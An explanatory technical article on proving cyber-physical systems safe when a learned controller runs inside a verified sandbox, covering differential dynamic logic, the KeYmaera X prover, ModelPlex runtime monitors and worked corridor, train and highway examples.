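# Formally verified controllers with learned components in cyber-physical systems

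## What does it mean to verify a controller that learns?

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software controls a physical process, such as a car that keeps its distance from the car ahead, a train that brakes before a signal or a robot that drives along a corridor. Formally verifying such a machine means proving, with a computer program checking every step, that it never reaches a dangerous state such as a collision. This is hard even when engineers write the control software by hand. It looks much harder when the software learns its behaviour through training, because nobody wrote down the rules it follows and further training may change them. Since 2008, André Platzer, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, and a changing group of colleagues have worked out one answer. They prove that the machine stays safe under any controller that respects certain limits,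 and they use a small piece of proved software to enforce those limits while the trained part chooses freely within them.

### The control loop

Nearly all cyber-physical systems run the same loop. Sensors measure something about the world, the controller computes a decision, and actuators such as motors or brakes carry it out. The world keeps changing for a fraction of a second before the loop repeats. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) uses a small wheeled robot that drives down a corridor towards an obstacle. The robot measures its distance *d* from the obstacle with a laser, picks a speed up to a maximum *V*, and sends that speed to its motors. Up to ε seconds pass before it measures again.

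The robot cannot sense the obstacle between two readings, so it may drive only if the obstacle is at least as far away as the robot could travel in that time (*d* ≥ ε*V*). With a top speed *V* of 25 centimetres per second and a delay ε of 0.22 seconds, the robot needs 5.5 centimetres of free space. If it has less, in the model it must stop. This condition does not depend on how the controller chose its speed, so it applies to both trained and hand-written controllers.

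Control engineers call the physical part of the system the plant. Here it is the robot's body, the corridor and whatever else moves in it. Engineers can rewrite the controller, but they can mostly only describe the plant, and their description may be wrong. As Bohrer and colleagues point out, a robot avoids collisions only if its control is correct, its brakes work and the other agents around it behave reasonably. An obstacle that rushes at the robot faster than the model allows can hit it whatever the software does. Every safety proof for a cyber-physical system therefore depends on assumptions about the plant, and a false assumption can cause a crash just as a programming error can.

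### Why test driving does not settle the matter

The obvious alternative to proof is to let the machine run and count the accidents. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated what that would take for self-driving cars. In the United States about 1.09 people die on the roads for every 100 million miles that people drive. Let *R* be the probability of getting through one mile without a death at that rate. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then complete *n* miles without a death with probability *R*ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, one needs *n* large enough for *R*ⁿ to fall to 5%, which gives

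*n* = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(*R*) ≈ 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need even longer tests because they would fail less often.

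When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. These are Waymo's own comparisons, but in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, similarly found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. In Austin, where the sample was small, the overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Injury rates can therefore be estimated by counting crashes, as Kalra and Paddock expected, because injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths and a few million miles can be enough.

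Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and has not yet driven enough miles to assess them separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Its 271 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths. Federal crash reports include at least one, which the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after another car hit him. The robotaxi was hardly at fault, but the human benchmark also counts deaths regardless of fault. Allowing for one death, the same calculation gives a requirement of about 435 million miles.

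Waymo's miles also come only after release, from commercial service on surface streets in five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow. The company calls the data "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to judge whether its cars are ready for the road. The data is little help to someone who must judge a car before release, or for roads and weather the fleet has not encountered.

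A proof covers every situation that a mathematical model allows, for an unlimited time, whereas a test covers only the situations that happened to come up. But a test runs the real machine in the real world, while a proof applies only to the model, which is a description of that machine and its surroundings. In a 2018 talk, *Safe AI for CPS*, Platzer gave two possible reasons why a program might fail despite a proof of its safety. Either the proof was wrong, or the model was not accurate enough. Computer-checked proofs greatly reduce the first problem, but the second is much harder to remove.

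### Controllers that learn

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) defines a learning problem by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the state that follows when the agent takes an action in a given state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each combination of state and action. In the paper's example, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another car. The state consists of the gap between the two cars and the speed at which the gap is changing, and the agent can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. The agent tries to find the policy (a rule that picks an action in every state) that collects the most reward over time.

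Q-learning, the simplest well-known method, keeps a table with one entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each state *s* and action *a*. The entry estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action *a* now and acts as well as it can afterwards. Suppose the agent takes the action, receives reward *r* and lands in state *s*′. It then moves the entry some way towards

*r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available in the new state and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network. Either way the agent needs no equations for the plant, because it can learn from samples of what happens, and this is much of the method's appeal. But it must explore: to find out what an action is worth it has to try the action, including in states where it has no idea of the result.

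A trained policy can be dangerous because the designer's reward only approximates good driving and because training visits some situations far more than others. The policy can earn a high average reward and still crash from particular starting states. Fulton and Platzer trained an ordinary Q-learning agent on the cruise-control task in simulation, then started its policy from each of 12,848 states, excluding those from which even full braking would end in a crash. After 1,000 training steps, the policy crashed from 10,644 of these states, and after 100,000 steps it still crashed from 10,492. This was a crude learner on a coarse grid of states. A stronger one would presumably crash much less often, but it would still come with no guarantee of safety.

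Exploration is dangerous because an agent learns what happens when it fails to brake by failing to brake. This is harmless in a simulator but could kill someone on a road, so agents are usually trained in simulation first. But a simulator is itself a model of the plant, and a policy that works for the simulated car may not work for the real one. An agent that keeps learning after release also keeps exploring. Fulton and Platzer note that most approaches to reinforcement learning guarantee neither the safety of the learned controller nor the safety of the actions taken during learning. The car and aircraft industries, however, expect evidence of safety before a system goes into use.

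### Three things one might prove

"Proving a learning system safe" can mean quite different things, and readers can easily think a proof shows more than it does.

One could prove a property of the trained network, for instance that its output stays within certain bounds for all inputs in a certain range. Katz and colleagues built a tool for such proofs, Reluplex, in 2017. Fulton and Platzer object that analysing a policy after training is appropriate only where the learning phase is not safety-critical, since the analysis comes too late to affect what the agent did while it learned. Even after training, a bound on the network's output does not by itself show that the car will avoid collisions, which also requires reasoning about how the car moves.

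One can instead verify the system around the network, proving that the machine stays safe whatever the network outputs. The network runs inside a sandbox, a loop of verified software that checks each proposed action and substitutes a safe one, such as stopping, when the check fails. Fulton and Platzer's safety theorem makes no assumptions about the learning algorithm, so it holds for a Q-table, a deep network or a random number generator, both during and after training.

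Finally, one could try to prove that the agent learned well, meaning that its policy is close to the best possible. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms have convergence theorems of this sort. A safe policy can still be far from the best. For example, a robot that never moves satisfies the corridor proof, and a car that always lets the gap grow will never hit the car in front.

Platzer's group proves the claim about the system, so a neural network with millions of parameters makes the proof no harder. But somebody must write a model of the plant that is simple enough to reason about and accurate enough to trust. The sandbox must also be able to measure the quantities it checks. Fulton and Platzer assume that the agent observes the entire state directly, which is reasonable when the input is a gap in metres but much less so when it is a camera image. The guarantee covers only the safety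 condition in the model. If that condition covers only walls, the robot could run over a cable without violating it.

### From a proved model to a running machine

Even a correct proof about a model does not yet make a robot safe. Bohrer and colleagues identify three gaps between the two.

The model uses real numbers, which have unlimited size and precision, but a processor uses fixed-length numbers. Rounding or overflow could make the processor evaluate *d* ≥ ε*V* as true when it is false in the corridor.

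The model's differential equations only approximate real motion. In the corridor model, the robot stops as soon as its speed command is zero, but the actual robot rolls about 2.5 centimetres when stopping from full speed.

The model permits a set of actions (any speed from zero to *V* when there is room), but a running program has to pick one, and a compiler has to translate that program into machine code without changing its meaning. The model deliberately leaves this choice open, omitting goals that do not matter for safety, such as saving power or giving a smooth ride. An agent can learn which of the permitted actions to choose.

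Mathematics can close the gaps in arithmetic and program code because number formats and compilers are mathematical objects, but no theorem can establish that a physical corridor obeys an equation. Software can at best compare each observed movement with what the proof requires and raise an alarm when they disagree.

Every verified system has a trusted base, the parts that are not proved correct but must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For the corridor robot, it includes the cores of the general-purpose provers, the solver that settles questions of arithmetic, and the drivers that report distance and time. The main purpose of the design is to keep the trained controller out of the trusted base, and it does so almost entirely. The proof holds even if the network makes bad decisions, but Bohrer and colleagues still have to assume that the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the memory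 of the sandbox that checks it.

The tools were developed over about ten years. In 2008, Platzer published differential dynamic logic, a logic for proving that all runs of a model end in safe states. In 2014, Mitsch and Platzer presented ModelPlex, which turns a proved model into checks that a machine can run while it operates; the journal version appeared in 2016. Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues presented KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, in 2015. In 2018, Bohrer, Tan, Mitsch, Myreen and Platzer presented VeriPhy, which compiles ModelPlex's checks to verified machine code using CakeML, a compiler that has itself been proved correct. In the same year, Fulton and Platzer introduced justified speculative control, in which a reinforcement-learning agent chooses only among actions that pass the checks. Once the observed motion no longer fits the model, the proof no longer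 applies, and the agent may choose any action.

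## How is a physical system proved safe for all time?

To prove that the corridor robot never hits the obstacle, an engineer must first write down exactly what the robot and its surroundings can do and what "never hits" means. In differential dynamic logic, or dL, engineers describe the system in a small programming language and state claims about it as formulas that contain such programs.

### The robot as a program

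Programs in dL are hybrid because they mix discrete steps, such as a controller choosing a new speed, with continuous motion along a differential equation. A hybrid program describes everything the robot and the corridor might do and is not meant to run on the robot, so it deliberately leaves much unspecified. The language has seven constructs.

| Construct | Meaning | In the corridor model |
|---|---|---|
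| `x := e` | sets *x* to the value of *e* | `t := 0` restarts a stopwatch |
| `x := *` | sets *x* to any real number | `v := *` picks some speed |
| `?Q` | carries on if *Q* is true, otherwise discards the run | `?(d ≥ εV)` checks for enough space |
| `x′ = f(x) & Q` | lets *x* follow the differential equation for any length of time while *Q* stays true | the robot rolls forward |
| `α ; β` | runs α, then β | control, then motion |
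| `α ∪ β` | runs either α or β | drive or stop |
| `α*` | repeats α any number of times, including zero | the control loop |

The model that Bohrer and colleagues prove safe uses all of them:

```
drive  =  ?(d ≥ εV);  v := *;  ?(0 ≤ v ≤ V)
stop   =  v := 0
ctrl   =  (drive ∪ stop);  t := 0
plant  =  { d′ = −v,  t′ = 1  &  t ≤ ε }
system =  (ctrl; plant)*
```

A run that takes the driving branch must first pass the test for enough space. It then sets its speed *v* to an arbitrary number and continues only if that number lies between 0 and *V*. An arbitrary choice followed by a test is the usual way to write "some value in this range". In the plant, the distance *d* shrinks at rate *v* while the stopwatch *t* counts up. The condition *t* ≤ ε limits the motion to ε seconds before the controller runs again. The motion may end sooner, so the model also covers a controller that runs at irregular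 intervals.

The formal meaning of a program is a set of pairs of states, where a state assigns a real number to every variable. A pair (ω, ν) belongs to the set if the program can start in ω and end in ν. For a test, the set pairs each state that passes with itself. For a choice between two programs, it is the union of their sets. For a differential equation, it contains (ω, ν) if some solution leads from ω to ν without leaving the region *Q*.

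### All runs, or at least one

Two kinds of formula connect programs to claims. The box formula [α]*P* is true in a state if *P* holds after every run of α that starts there. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩*P* is true if *P* holds after at least one run. Safety needs the box, because a single bad run is a crash. Diamonds express that something is possible, and ModelPlex uses them to work out whether the model could have produced a step that the sensors observed. The safety claim for the corridor is

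*d* ≥ 0 ∧ *V* ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0 → [system] *d* ≥ 0.

The formula means that if the robot starts on the near side of the obstacle, it is still there after every run of the system. It is valid if it is true in every state. *V* and ε stand for any non-negative numbers, so one proof covers both slow and fast robots.

Because some runs are discarded, it is possible to prove such a formula and learn nothing from it. If the modeller forgot the stop action, a robot 3 centimetres from the obstacle would fail the only remaining test and the control loop could not run even once. The box formula would be true of that state because nothing happens in it, but the proof would not cover what a real robot does there. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023), a method for finding safe control conditions automatically, therefore requires a solution to be safe and to offer at least one action in every state that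 the invariant covers.

The constraint after the "&" in a differential equation is also an assumption of the proof. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) explains dL with a water tank whose level *x* must stay between 0 and a maximum *m*. The plant has the constraint *x* ≥ 0, so the lower bound holds by assumption and the controller only has to prevent overflow. This is harmless because a tank's water level cannot be negative. But a careless modeller could use the same notation to assume that a car never reaches a wall, and the proof would then assume the safety property it was meant to establish.

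### The proof

The proof for the corridor robot uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every round of the loop preserves. The invariant here is the starting assumption that *d* ≥ 0, *V* ≥ 0 and ε ≥ 0, which includes the safety claim *d* ≥ 0. We must still prove that one round of control and motion, starting from any state where the invariant holds, ends in a state where it holds again. *V* and ε never change, so we only need to prove that *d* ≥ 0 still holds after the round.

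The condition *d* ≥ 0 is too weak to survive the motion by itself. A robot at *d* = 0 with a positive speed satisfies it and violates it an instant later. The proof needs a condition that takes account of the time left until the next decision:

*d* ≥ *v*(ε − *t*).

The right-hand side is the distance the robot can still cover before the controller runs again.

This condition holds after every control choice. If the robot stops, then *v* = 0 and the condition reduces to *d* ≥ 0, which was already true. If it drives, the stopwatch has just restarted, so the condition becomes *d* ≥ ε*v*. The robot drives only if *d* ≥ ε*V*, and *v* ≤ *V*, so *d* ≥ ε*V* ≥ ε*v*.

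The motion preserves it. The left-hand side *d* changes at the rate −*v*. On the right, *v* and ε are constant and *t* grows at rate 1, so *v*(ε − *t*) also changes at the rate −*v*. The difference between the two sides therefore stays constant.

When the motion ends, *t* is at most ε and *v* is not negative. The right-hand side is therefore at least 0, and so is *d*. The invariant holds again and the next round can begin.

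With the real robot's numbers (ε = 0.22 seconds, *V* = 25 centimetres per second), the robot might start 10 centimetres from the obstacle and pick a speed of 20 centimetres per second. It can travel 4.4 centimetres before the next decision, which would leave it 5.6 centimetres away. After a tenth of a second it is 8 centimetres away and can still travel 2.4, which again leaves 5.6. At the next decision it is 5.6 centimetres away, just above the required 5.5, so it may drive at full speed. That takes it to a millimetre from the obstacle, where it can only stop.

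This argument compares two rates of change, so it does not require solving the differential equation. The corridor's equation is easy to solve, but many physical systems have equations whose solutions are unknown or too complicated for the arithmetic that follows. In general, a condition such as a ≤ b holds throughout a motion if it holds at the start and, under the equation, the rate of change of a never exceeds that of b. Such a condition is called a differential invariant.

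### Any number of rounds

Each run of the loop has a finite number of rounds. The invariant holds after zero rounds by assumption. If it holds after *n* rounds, it holds after *n* + 1, because the proof above started from an arbitrary state that satisfies it. By induction, it holds after any number of rounds. It also holds between decisions, because the differential equation may stop after any duration. Each moment of the drive is therefore the end of some run, and the box formula covers all runs.

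Many verification tools compute the states that a system can reach step by step, up to a time limit. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) point out in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* that a proof by induction has no such limit, so a guarantee for a car does not depend on how long the trip is. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* that the predator-prey task in a 2025 competition for verification tools covered only 3.64 units of time. They proved that a game version of that system, in which a forest department can release more animals at intervals, is safe for unlimited time.

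### A set of allowed actions

The corridor proof holds for every sequence of speeds that the model permits. The set of permitted speeds varies from state to state, and Platzer's group calls such a set a control envelope.

Kabra and colleagues note in *CESAR* that one proof of an envelope applies to many controllers built for different purposes, including industrial ones too complex to verify directly. The controller can also be a neural network. If the network outputs a speed of 17 and 17 lies in the envelope, the robot's next motion is one of the model's runs, which the box formula already covers.

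A larger envelope gives a learner more actions to choose from, and the corridor envelope is smaller than it needs to be. With 4 centimetres of space the robot must stop, because 4 is less than ε*V* = 5.5. Yet it could safely move forward at up to 18 centimetres per second, since it would cover less than 4 centimetres before its next decision. With a better envelope, the controller would pick the speed *v* first and then test whether *d* ≥ ε*v*. The proof would be almost the same. Prebet and colleagues use a rule of this kind for their introductory example and recommend envelopes as wide as safety allows.

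For systems with inertia, working out the conditions takes more thought. The train model in *CESAR* has a train at position *p* with speed *v* that must not pass a point *e*. It can accelerate at rate *A* or brake at rate *B*, and its controller runs at least every *T* seconds. Braking from speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/2*B*, so the train can be saved only if

*e* − *p* > *v*²/2*B*.

Braking is always allowed. Accelerating is allowed only if the train will still have its braking distance at the next decision, when it will be further along and faster:

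*e* − *p* > *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/2*B*.

A train travelling at 20 metres per second can accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared and brake at 1, and its controller makes a decision every second. It needs 200 metres to stop, but it may accelerate only if it has more than about 230 metres left. Between those two distances the envelope allows only braking, so a learned controller has no choice to make.

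### KeYmaera X

A person could make a mistake in any of these steps, and realistic proofs have far more steps. The program KeYmaera X checks them. It is the third prover for dL, after KeYmaera (2007) and KeYmaeraD (2011), and shares no code with either.

The design of the first KeYmaera shows why its developers started over. They had built it on an existing prover for Java programs, which automatically applied each proof rule in wider contexts than the rule's author had written down. This saves work for most rules, but *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2020) explains that it can make the loop rule prove false claims. The prover could carry facts about the starting state into the proof that a round preserves the invariant. Imagine a robot that starts 100 centimetres from an obstacle and always drives at full speed. If the fact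 "*d* = 100" were available in every round, one could prove that each round ends safely at 94.5 centimetres and conclude that the robot is safe forever, although it would hit the obstacle after four seconds.

KeYmaera X has a small core that alone can declare a formula proved. The developers put it at about 2,000 lines of code on the KeYmaera X website. The core contains a fixed list of axioms, each of them a concrete formula, and a rule for substituting particular programs and conditions into them. One axiom, for example, is

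[α ∪ β]*P* ↔ [α]*P* ∧ [β]*P*,

which means that a choice between two programs is safe exactly if both are. The robot's proof uses it to split into the case of driving and the case of stopping.

The rest of the prover searches for proofs. Tactics, small programs that combine many axiom steps, submit each step to the core. Users can write their own tactics in a language called Bellerophon. A faulty tactic may waste time or fail, but it cannot make the core accept a false formula. The same is true of a wrong guess from Pegasus, a component that guesses differential invariants.

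The core's axioms reduce a claim about a program to questions about real numbers, such as whether *d* ≥ ε*V*, 0 ≤ *v* ≤ *V* and ε ≥ 0 together imply *d* ≥ ε*v*. Algorithms exist that settle every question of this kind, and KeYmaera X leaves this work to outside software. Its developers recommend the commercial system Mathematica in the installation guide, and they supply a free solver, Z3, that can do less. If the solver wrongly reports that such an implication holds, KeYmaera X accepts a false theorem. The core's 2,000 lines are therefore only part of the trusted base. VeriPhy re-checks KeYmaera X proofs with a second program, but it also relies on the arithmetic being correct.

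Arithmetic is also where proofs get stuck. The general algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the question. When Kabra and colleagues made CESAR simplify formulas between steps, it finished one problem in 26 seconds that it had not finished in 20 minutes without the simplification.

### What completeness does and does not promise

A set of proof rules is complete if every valid formula has a proof. No set of rules is complete for programs with loops over numbers, but in 2008 Platzer proved that the rules of dL are complete relative to differential equations. This means that every valid formula has a proof if all truths about differential equations alone may be assumed. A proof of a valid formula therefore never fails because dL lacks a rule for loops, choices or tests. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025)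 mentions that differential game logic, which extends dL to two opposing players, also has a relatively complete set of rules.

The completeness theorem does not provide a way to find the proof, however. In a 2026 study, Kabra and colleagues assembled five difficult problems, including a train with air brakes and a nuclear coolant system. All five have proofs, but KeYmaera X's built-in automation found none of them. Completeness also does not ensure that the model matches the physical system.

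### What people still have to supply

For most of the history of these tools, a person had to write the model, define what counts as safe, and find the invariants. Given the invariants, proofs for models as simple as the corridor were typically automatic, according to Bohrer and colleagues. The hard part was finding the invariants and the conditions for each action. In *CESAR*, Kabra and colleagues observe that engineers are good at listing a machine's possible actions and writing its equations but much worse at saying exactly when each action is safe, and most first designs are wrong.

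Their method, CESAR, automates that part. The engineer writes the model with blanks where the conditions should be, and CESAR treats filling them as a game in which a controller tries to keep the system safe against an adversary. The states from which the controller can win forever are the best possible invariant. That game contains a loop, so CESAR solves an easier one in which the controller must choose a single action, such as braking, and continue it permanently. If a train would stay safe under permanent braking, its current state is safe. The resulting condition is the *v*²/2*B* formula above, and CESAR can prove that no wider one exists. Where a single action is not enough, as for a robot that must drive along a corridor and then turn a corner, CESAR allows the controller a limited number of switches. CESAR needs equations that it can solve or approximate, and the computation required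 for the arithmetic limits the size of the problems it can handle.

Language models have since automated more of the work. In the 2026 study, Kabra and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 propose a proof, ran it in KeYmaera X, had the model summarise what went wrong, and repeated the process. With a budget of 24 dollars per problem, this method proved all five problems, but only two when the summaries were left out. A human expert had needed three days to complete the coolant system proof. Two separate batches of runs each found one in under 50 minutes, for about seven and six dollars.

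It is reasonable to accept such proofs even from a system that often makes mistakes, because the prover checks every step and rejects wrong proposals. Most uses of language models have no comparable check. However, five problems chosen by the system's developers are a small test.

When it also had to find the envelope, the same approach solved four of the five problems with ten dollars for each. It failed on the coolant system, although it had found a proof for that system when the conditions were given. People still supplied the model, the safety condition and an informal description of the kind of controller they wanted.

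Writing the formal model of the system is harder to automate. In a 2025 paper, Kabra and colleagues gave language models 20 undergraduate problems about moving objects and asked for a formal description of each. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 70% of them, counting the best of five attempts, compared with 45% for GPT-4.1 and 20% for GPT-4o. o3's best attempts at the other six problems may have been correct, but the checking software could not handle them, so a better language model alone would not necessarily raise the score.

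One of the paper's examples shows how a model can be wrong without looking wrong. The task was to find the average speed of a point that moves in three phases. The first version of the model allowed every phase to last zero seconds, in which case the point never moved and any average speed counted as correct. The checker caught this because it had the textbook answer to compare against. The textbook answer, in turn, was right only under assumptions that the book had not stated, such as a distance greater than zero. For a real robot in a real corridor, there is no known correct answer to check against. There, as the paper notes, one can compare the model's predictions with measurements from test runs, which provides evidence but not proof.

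### A highway, proved and then simulated

People have used KeYmaera X on much larger systems than the corridor. *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover* (Mitsch, 2018) lists vertical avoidance manoeuvres in ACAS X, the next-generation collision avoidance system for aircraft, and obstacle avoidance for ground robots. The most instructive case for learned controllers is the highway study by Prebet and colleagues. It addresses a challenge that a formal methods conference set in 2025, in which a neural network drives a car and must not hit nearby vehicles.

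Their model has one lane, the network's own car and one other car, either ahead or behind. The other car may change its acceleration whenever it likes, within physical limits. The network's car reacts at least every *T* seconds, and its brakes may be weaker than those of the other car. When the network's car is the one behind, the key condition compares where both cars would come to rest:

*x* + *v*²/2*b* + *L* < *y* + *w*²/2*B*.

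Here *x* and *v* are the position and speed of the car behind, *y* and *w* those of the car in front, *L* is the length of a car, *b* is the braking that the car behind can count on, and *B* is the hardest braking the car in front could manage. If both drive at 30 metres per second, with *b* = 3 and *B* = 6 metres per second squared, the car behind needs 150 metres to stop and the car in front only 75, so the car behind must keep more than 75 metres plus a car length. It may choose any acceleration that leaves the condition true at its next decision, and otherwise it must brake. Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that under this rule no collision happens on a trip of any length, provided a crash is not already unavoidable at the start.

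When they tried to connect the proof to the simulator that came with the challenge, they found that the two defined "brake" differently. In the written specification, "brake" means that the car slows down. In the simulator's configuration for the supplied networks, "brake" lowered a target speed by one step, and a simple controller then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If the car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" lowered the target to 15, so the car sped up. The proof was therefore correct for the specification but did not apply to the simulated car.

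Prebet and colleagues trained new networks with a simulator setting in which the network brakes and accelerates directly, but analysis still found states in which the first of these networks chose unsafe actions. The simulated traffic also departed from the model so often that, under a strict check of the observed motion, the proof would not have applied in most situations. They had to settle for checking whether the current state satisfied the invariant. The mismatch between model and simulator went unnoticed until someone had to write a formula for braking. Prebet and colleagues call it a model-to-simulation gap and regard it as an important obstacle to safe neural controllers.

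## How does a running system check that the proof still applies?

Prebet and colleagues noticed the two meanings of "brake" because they had to connect a proof to a simulator. A machine can also depart from its model while it runs, when a valve sticks, a sensor slips or an obstacle starts to move. ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer introduced in 2014, checks during operation whether the model allows each step the sensors have observed. As long as it has allowed every step so far, the safety theorem about the model also covers the real machine.

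### An alarm that comes too late

A safety theorem has the form

*A* → [system] *S*,

where *A* stands for the starting assumptions and *S* for the safety condition. Platzer, in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the parts of this formula and considers what a monitor could do about each. If sensors can measure the starting assumptions, a monitor can check them once and keep the machine switched off when they fail. It can check each decision of the controller and override the bad ones. Physical motion has no source code to inspect, so there a monitor can only observe and compare.

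The safety condition *S* is the easiest part to monitor, but monitoring it detects a violation too late to prevent it. In the corridor, the check *d* ≥ 0 fails only once the robot has passed the point it must not reach. In Mitsch and Platzer's example of a water tank whose level must stay between 0 and *m*, the check fails only after the tank has overflowed.

Checking the invariant can reveal a problem earlier than checking the safety condition, because an invariant can be stricter, but it can still reveal the problem too late. In the previous section's example, the invariant is that the train always has more than its braking distance of 200 metres left. Suppose a check finds the train 185 metres from the point it must not pass. The train has not passed the point yet, but full braking will now carry it 15 metres beyond. Once the invariant is false, the proof no longer guarantees that the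 fallback works.

Checking the current state also misses the action about to happen. A robot 3 centimetres from the obstacle satisfies the corridor's invariant. If its controller has just chosen a speed of 25 centimetres per second, it will hit the obstacle 0.12 seconds later, before the next decision. A useful monitor therefore has to compare the state before each step with the state after it, and reject a bad step while the invariant still holds.

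### Turning a claim about the model into arithmetic

Let plain letters stand for the values before a step and letters with a plus sign for the values after it. The claim that the model can get from the old state to the new one is then a diamond formula:

⟨system⟩(*d* = *d*⁺ ∧ *v* = *v*⁺ ∧ *t* = *t*⁺).

The diamond formula is true if at least one run of the model starts with the old values and ends with the new ones. A box formula would be wrong here because it requires every run to end with the new values. The model leaves the robot's speed open, so most of its runs end somewhere other than where the real robot did.

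This formula is already an exact monitor, but a robot could hardly evaluate it several times a second. It contains a loop, open choices and a differential equation, so evaluating it directly would mean searching through possible runs. Mitsch and Platzer simplify it beforehand with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, which tries to prove the formula without any measurements. The proof can't be finished, because the formula's truth depends on those measurements, but each axiom the prover applies removes a piece of the program. When no program is left, the unproved remainder is plain arithmetic about old and new values, which serves as the monitor. If the arithmetic is true for the machine's measurements at a given step, that completes the proof for that step.

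Deciding whether an arithmetic formula holds for all possible numbers is slow, and it is the step where proofs get stuck. The running system only evaluates the formula for particular numbers, which takes time proportional to the formula's length.

The arithmetic formula has to imply the diamond formula but need not be equivalent to it. A stricter formula may raise a false alarm by rejecting a step that the model allows, but it can never accept a step that the model forbids. Mitsch and Platzer use this freedom to remove the loop. If one round of control and motion can produce the step, the loop can too, so the monitor only considers a single round.

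### The corridor robot's controller monitor

The simplest monitor checks the controller's decision before the robot moves. A differential equation may run for no time at all, provided that its constraint (here *t* ≤ ε) holds at the start. The motion can therefore drop out, and the formula to simplify is

⟨(drive ∪ stop); t := 0⟩(*d*⁺ = *d* ∧ *v*⁺ = *v* ∧ *t*⁺ = *t* ∧ *t* ≤ ε).

The last instruction sets *t* to 0, so the prover replaces *t* with 0 in the conditions that follow. They become *t*⁺ = 0 and 0 ≤ ε.

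Some run of "drive or stop" reaches the new state if some run of either branch does, so the choice becomes an "or".

The stopping branch sets *v* to 0, and *v*⁺ must equal *v*, which leaves *v*⁺ = 0.

The driving branch begins with a test, which becomes the condition *d* ≥ εV. The arbitrary choice of speed that follows becomes "there is some *v*" with 0 ≤ *v* ≤ *V* and *v*⁺ = *v*. Since *v* must equal *v*⁺, this simplifies to 0 ≤ *v*⁺ ≤ *V*.

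Putting the pieces together, and adding the model's assumption that *V* is not negative, gives the formula that Bohrer and colleagues obtained automatically from KeYmaera X, written here with its clauses in a different order:

*d*⁺ = *d* ∧ *t*⁺ = 0 ∧ *V* ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ ε ∧ (*v*⁺ = 0 ∨ (*d* ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ *v*⁺ ≤ *V*)).

The bracket at the end checks the controller's decision. Either the new speed must be zero, or there must be room to drive and the new speed must be within the limit. The clauses 0 ≤ ε and *V* ≥ 0 catch a robot configured with impossible constants. The clause *t*⁺ = 0 requires the controller to restart the stopwatch, since otherwise the robot would misjudge how long it has been driving. The clause *d*⁺ = *d* prevents the controller from changing the distance reading. Without it, a faulty controller could get a high speed accepted by overwriting a small distance with a large one.

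With the real robot's numbers, a speed of 20 centimetres per second passes the check at a distance of 10 centimetres. At 4 centimetres, a speed of 10 centimetres per second fails, and the fallback sets the speed to zero. The rejected speed is physically safe, but the corridor envelope is narrower there than safety requires. A command to reverse also fails, although backing away from the obstacle could not cause a collision with it. The monitor rejects even safe actions if the model excludes them, so a failed check means only that the proof does not cover the action.

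### Three monitors

ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor, which guard different moments of the control cycle.

| Monitor | What it compares | When it runs | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | the last two measured states with one full round of the model | at the start of a cycle, before the controller | the proof no longer covers the machine, and a fail-safe action starts |
| Controller monitor | the state before and after the controller's decision | before the command reaches the motors | the fallback replaces the command |
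| Prediction monitor | the proposed command with every motion that stays within a stated deviation from the model | before the command reaches the motors | the fallback replaces the command |

The theorem for the model monitor assumes a model with a safety proof and a sequence of measured states, the first of which satisfies the starting assumptions. If every consecutive pair of states passes the monitor, then every state in the sequence is safe. This holds because each passing pair corresponds to a run of the model, and each run starts where the previous one ended. Together they form one long run of the loop, and the box formula covers every such run. The basic theorem also assumes that everything except the model's changing variables stays constant, so strictly it would not apply to a tank whose water temperature varies. Mitsch and Platzer add a corollary that lifts this restriction for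 quantities that play no role in the model, the safety condition or the monitor. Constants that do play a role, such as the tank's maximum level, must still stay constant, and the monitor can include extra clauses to check that.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the invariant holds and a decision passes the controller monitor, the invariant still holds afterwards and the model has some motion available from there. The controller monitor therefore needs another monitor to confirm that the invariant holds at the start of each cycle.

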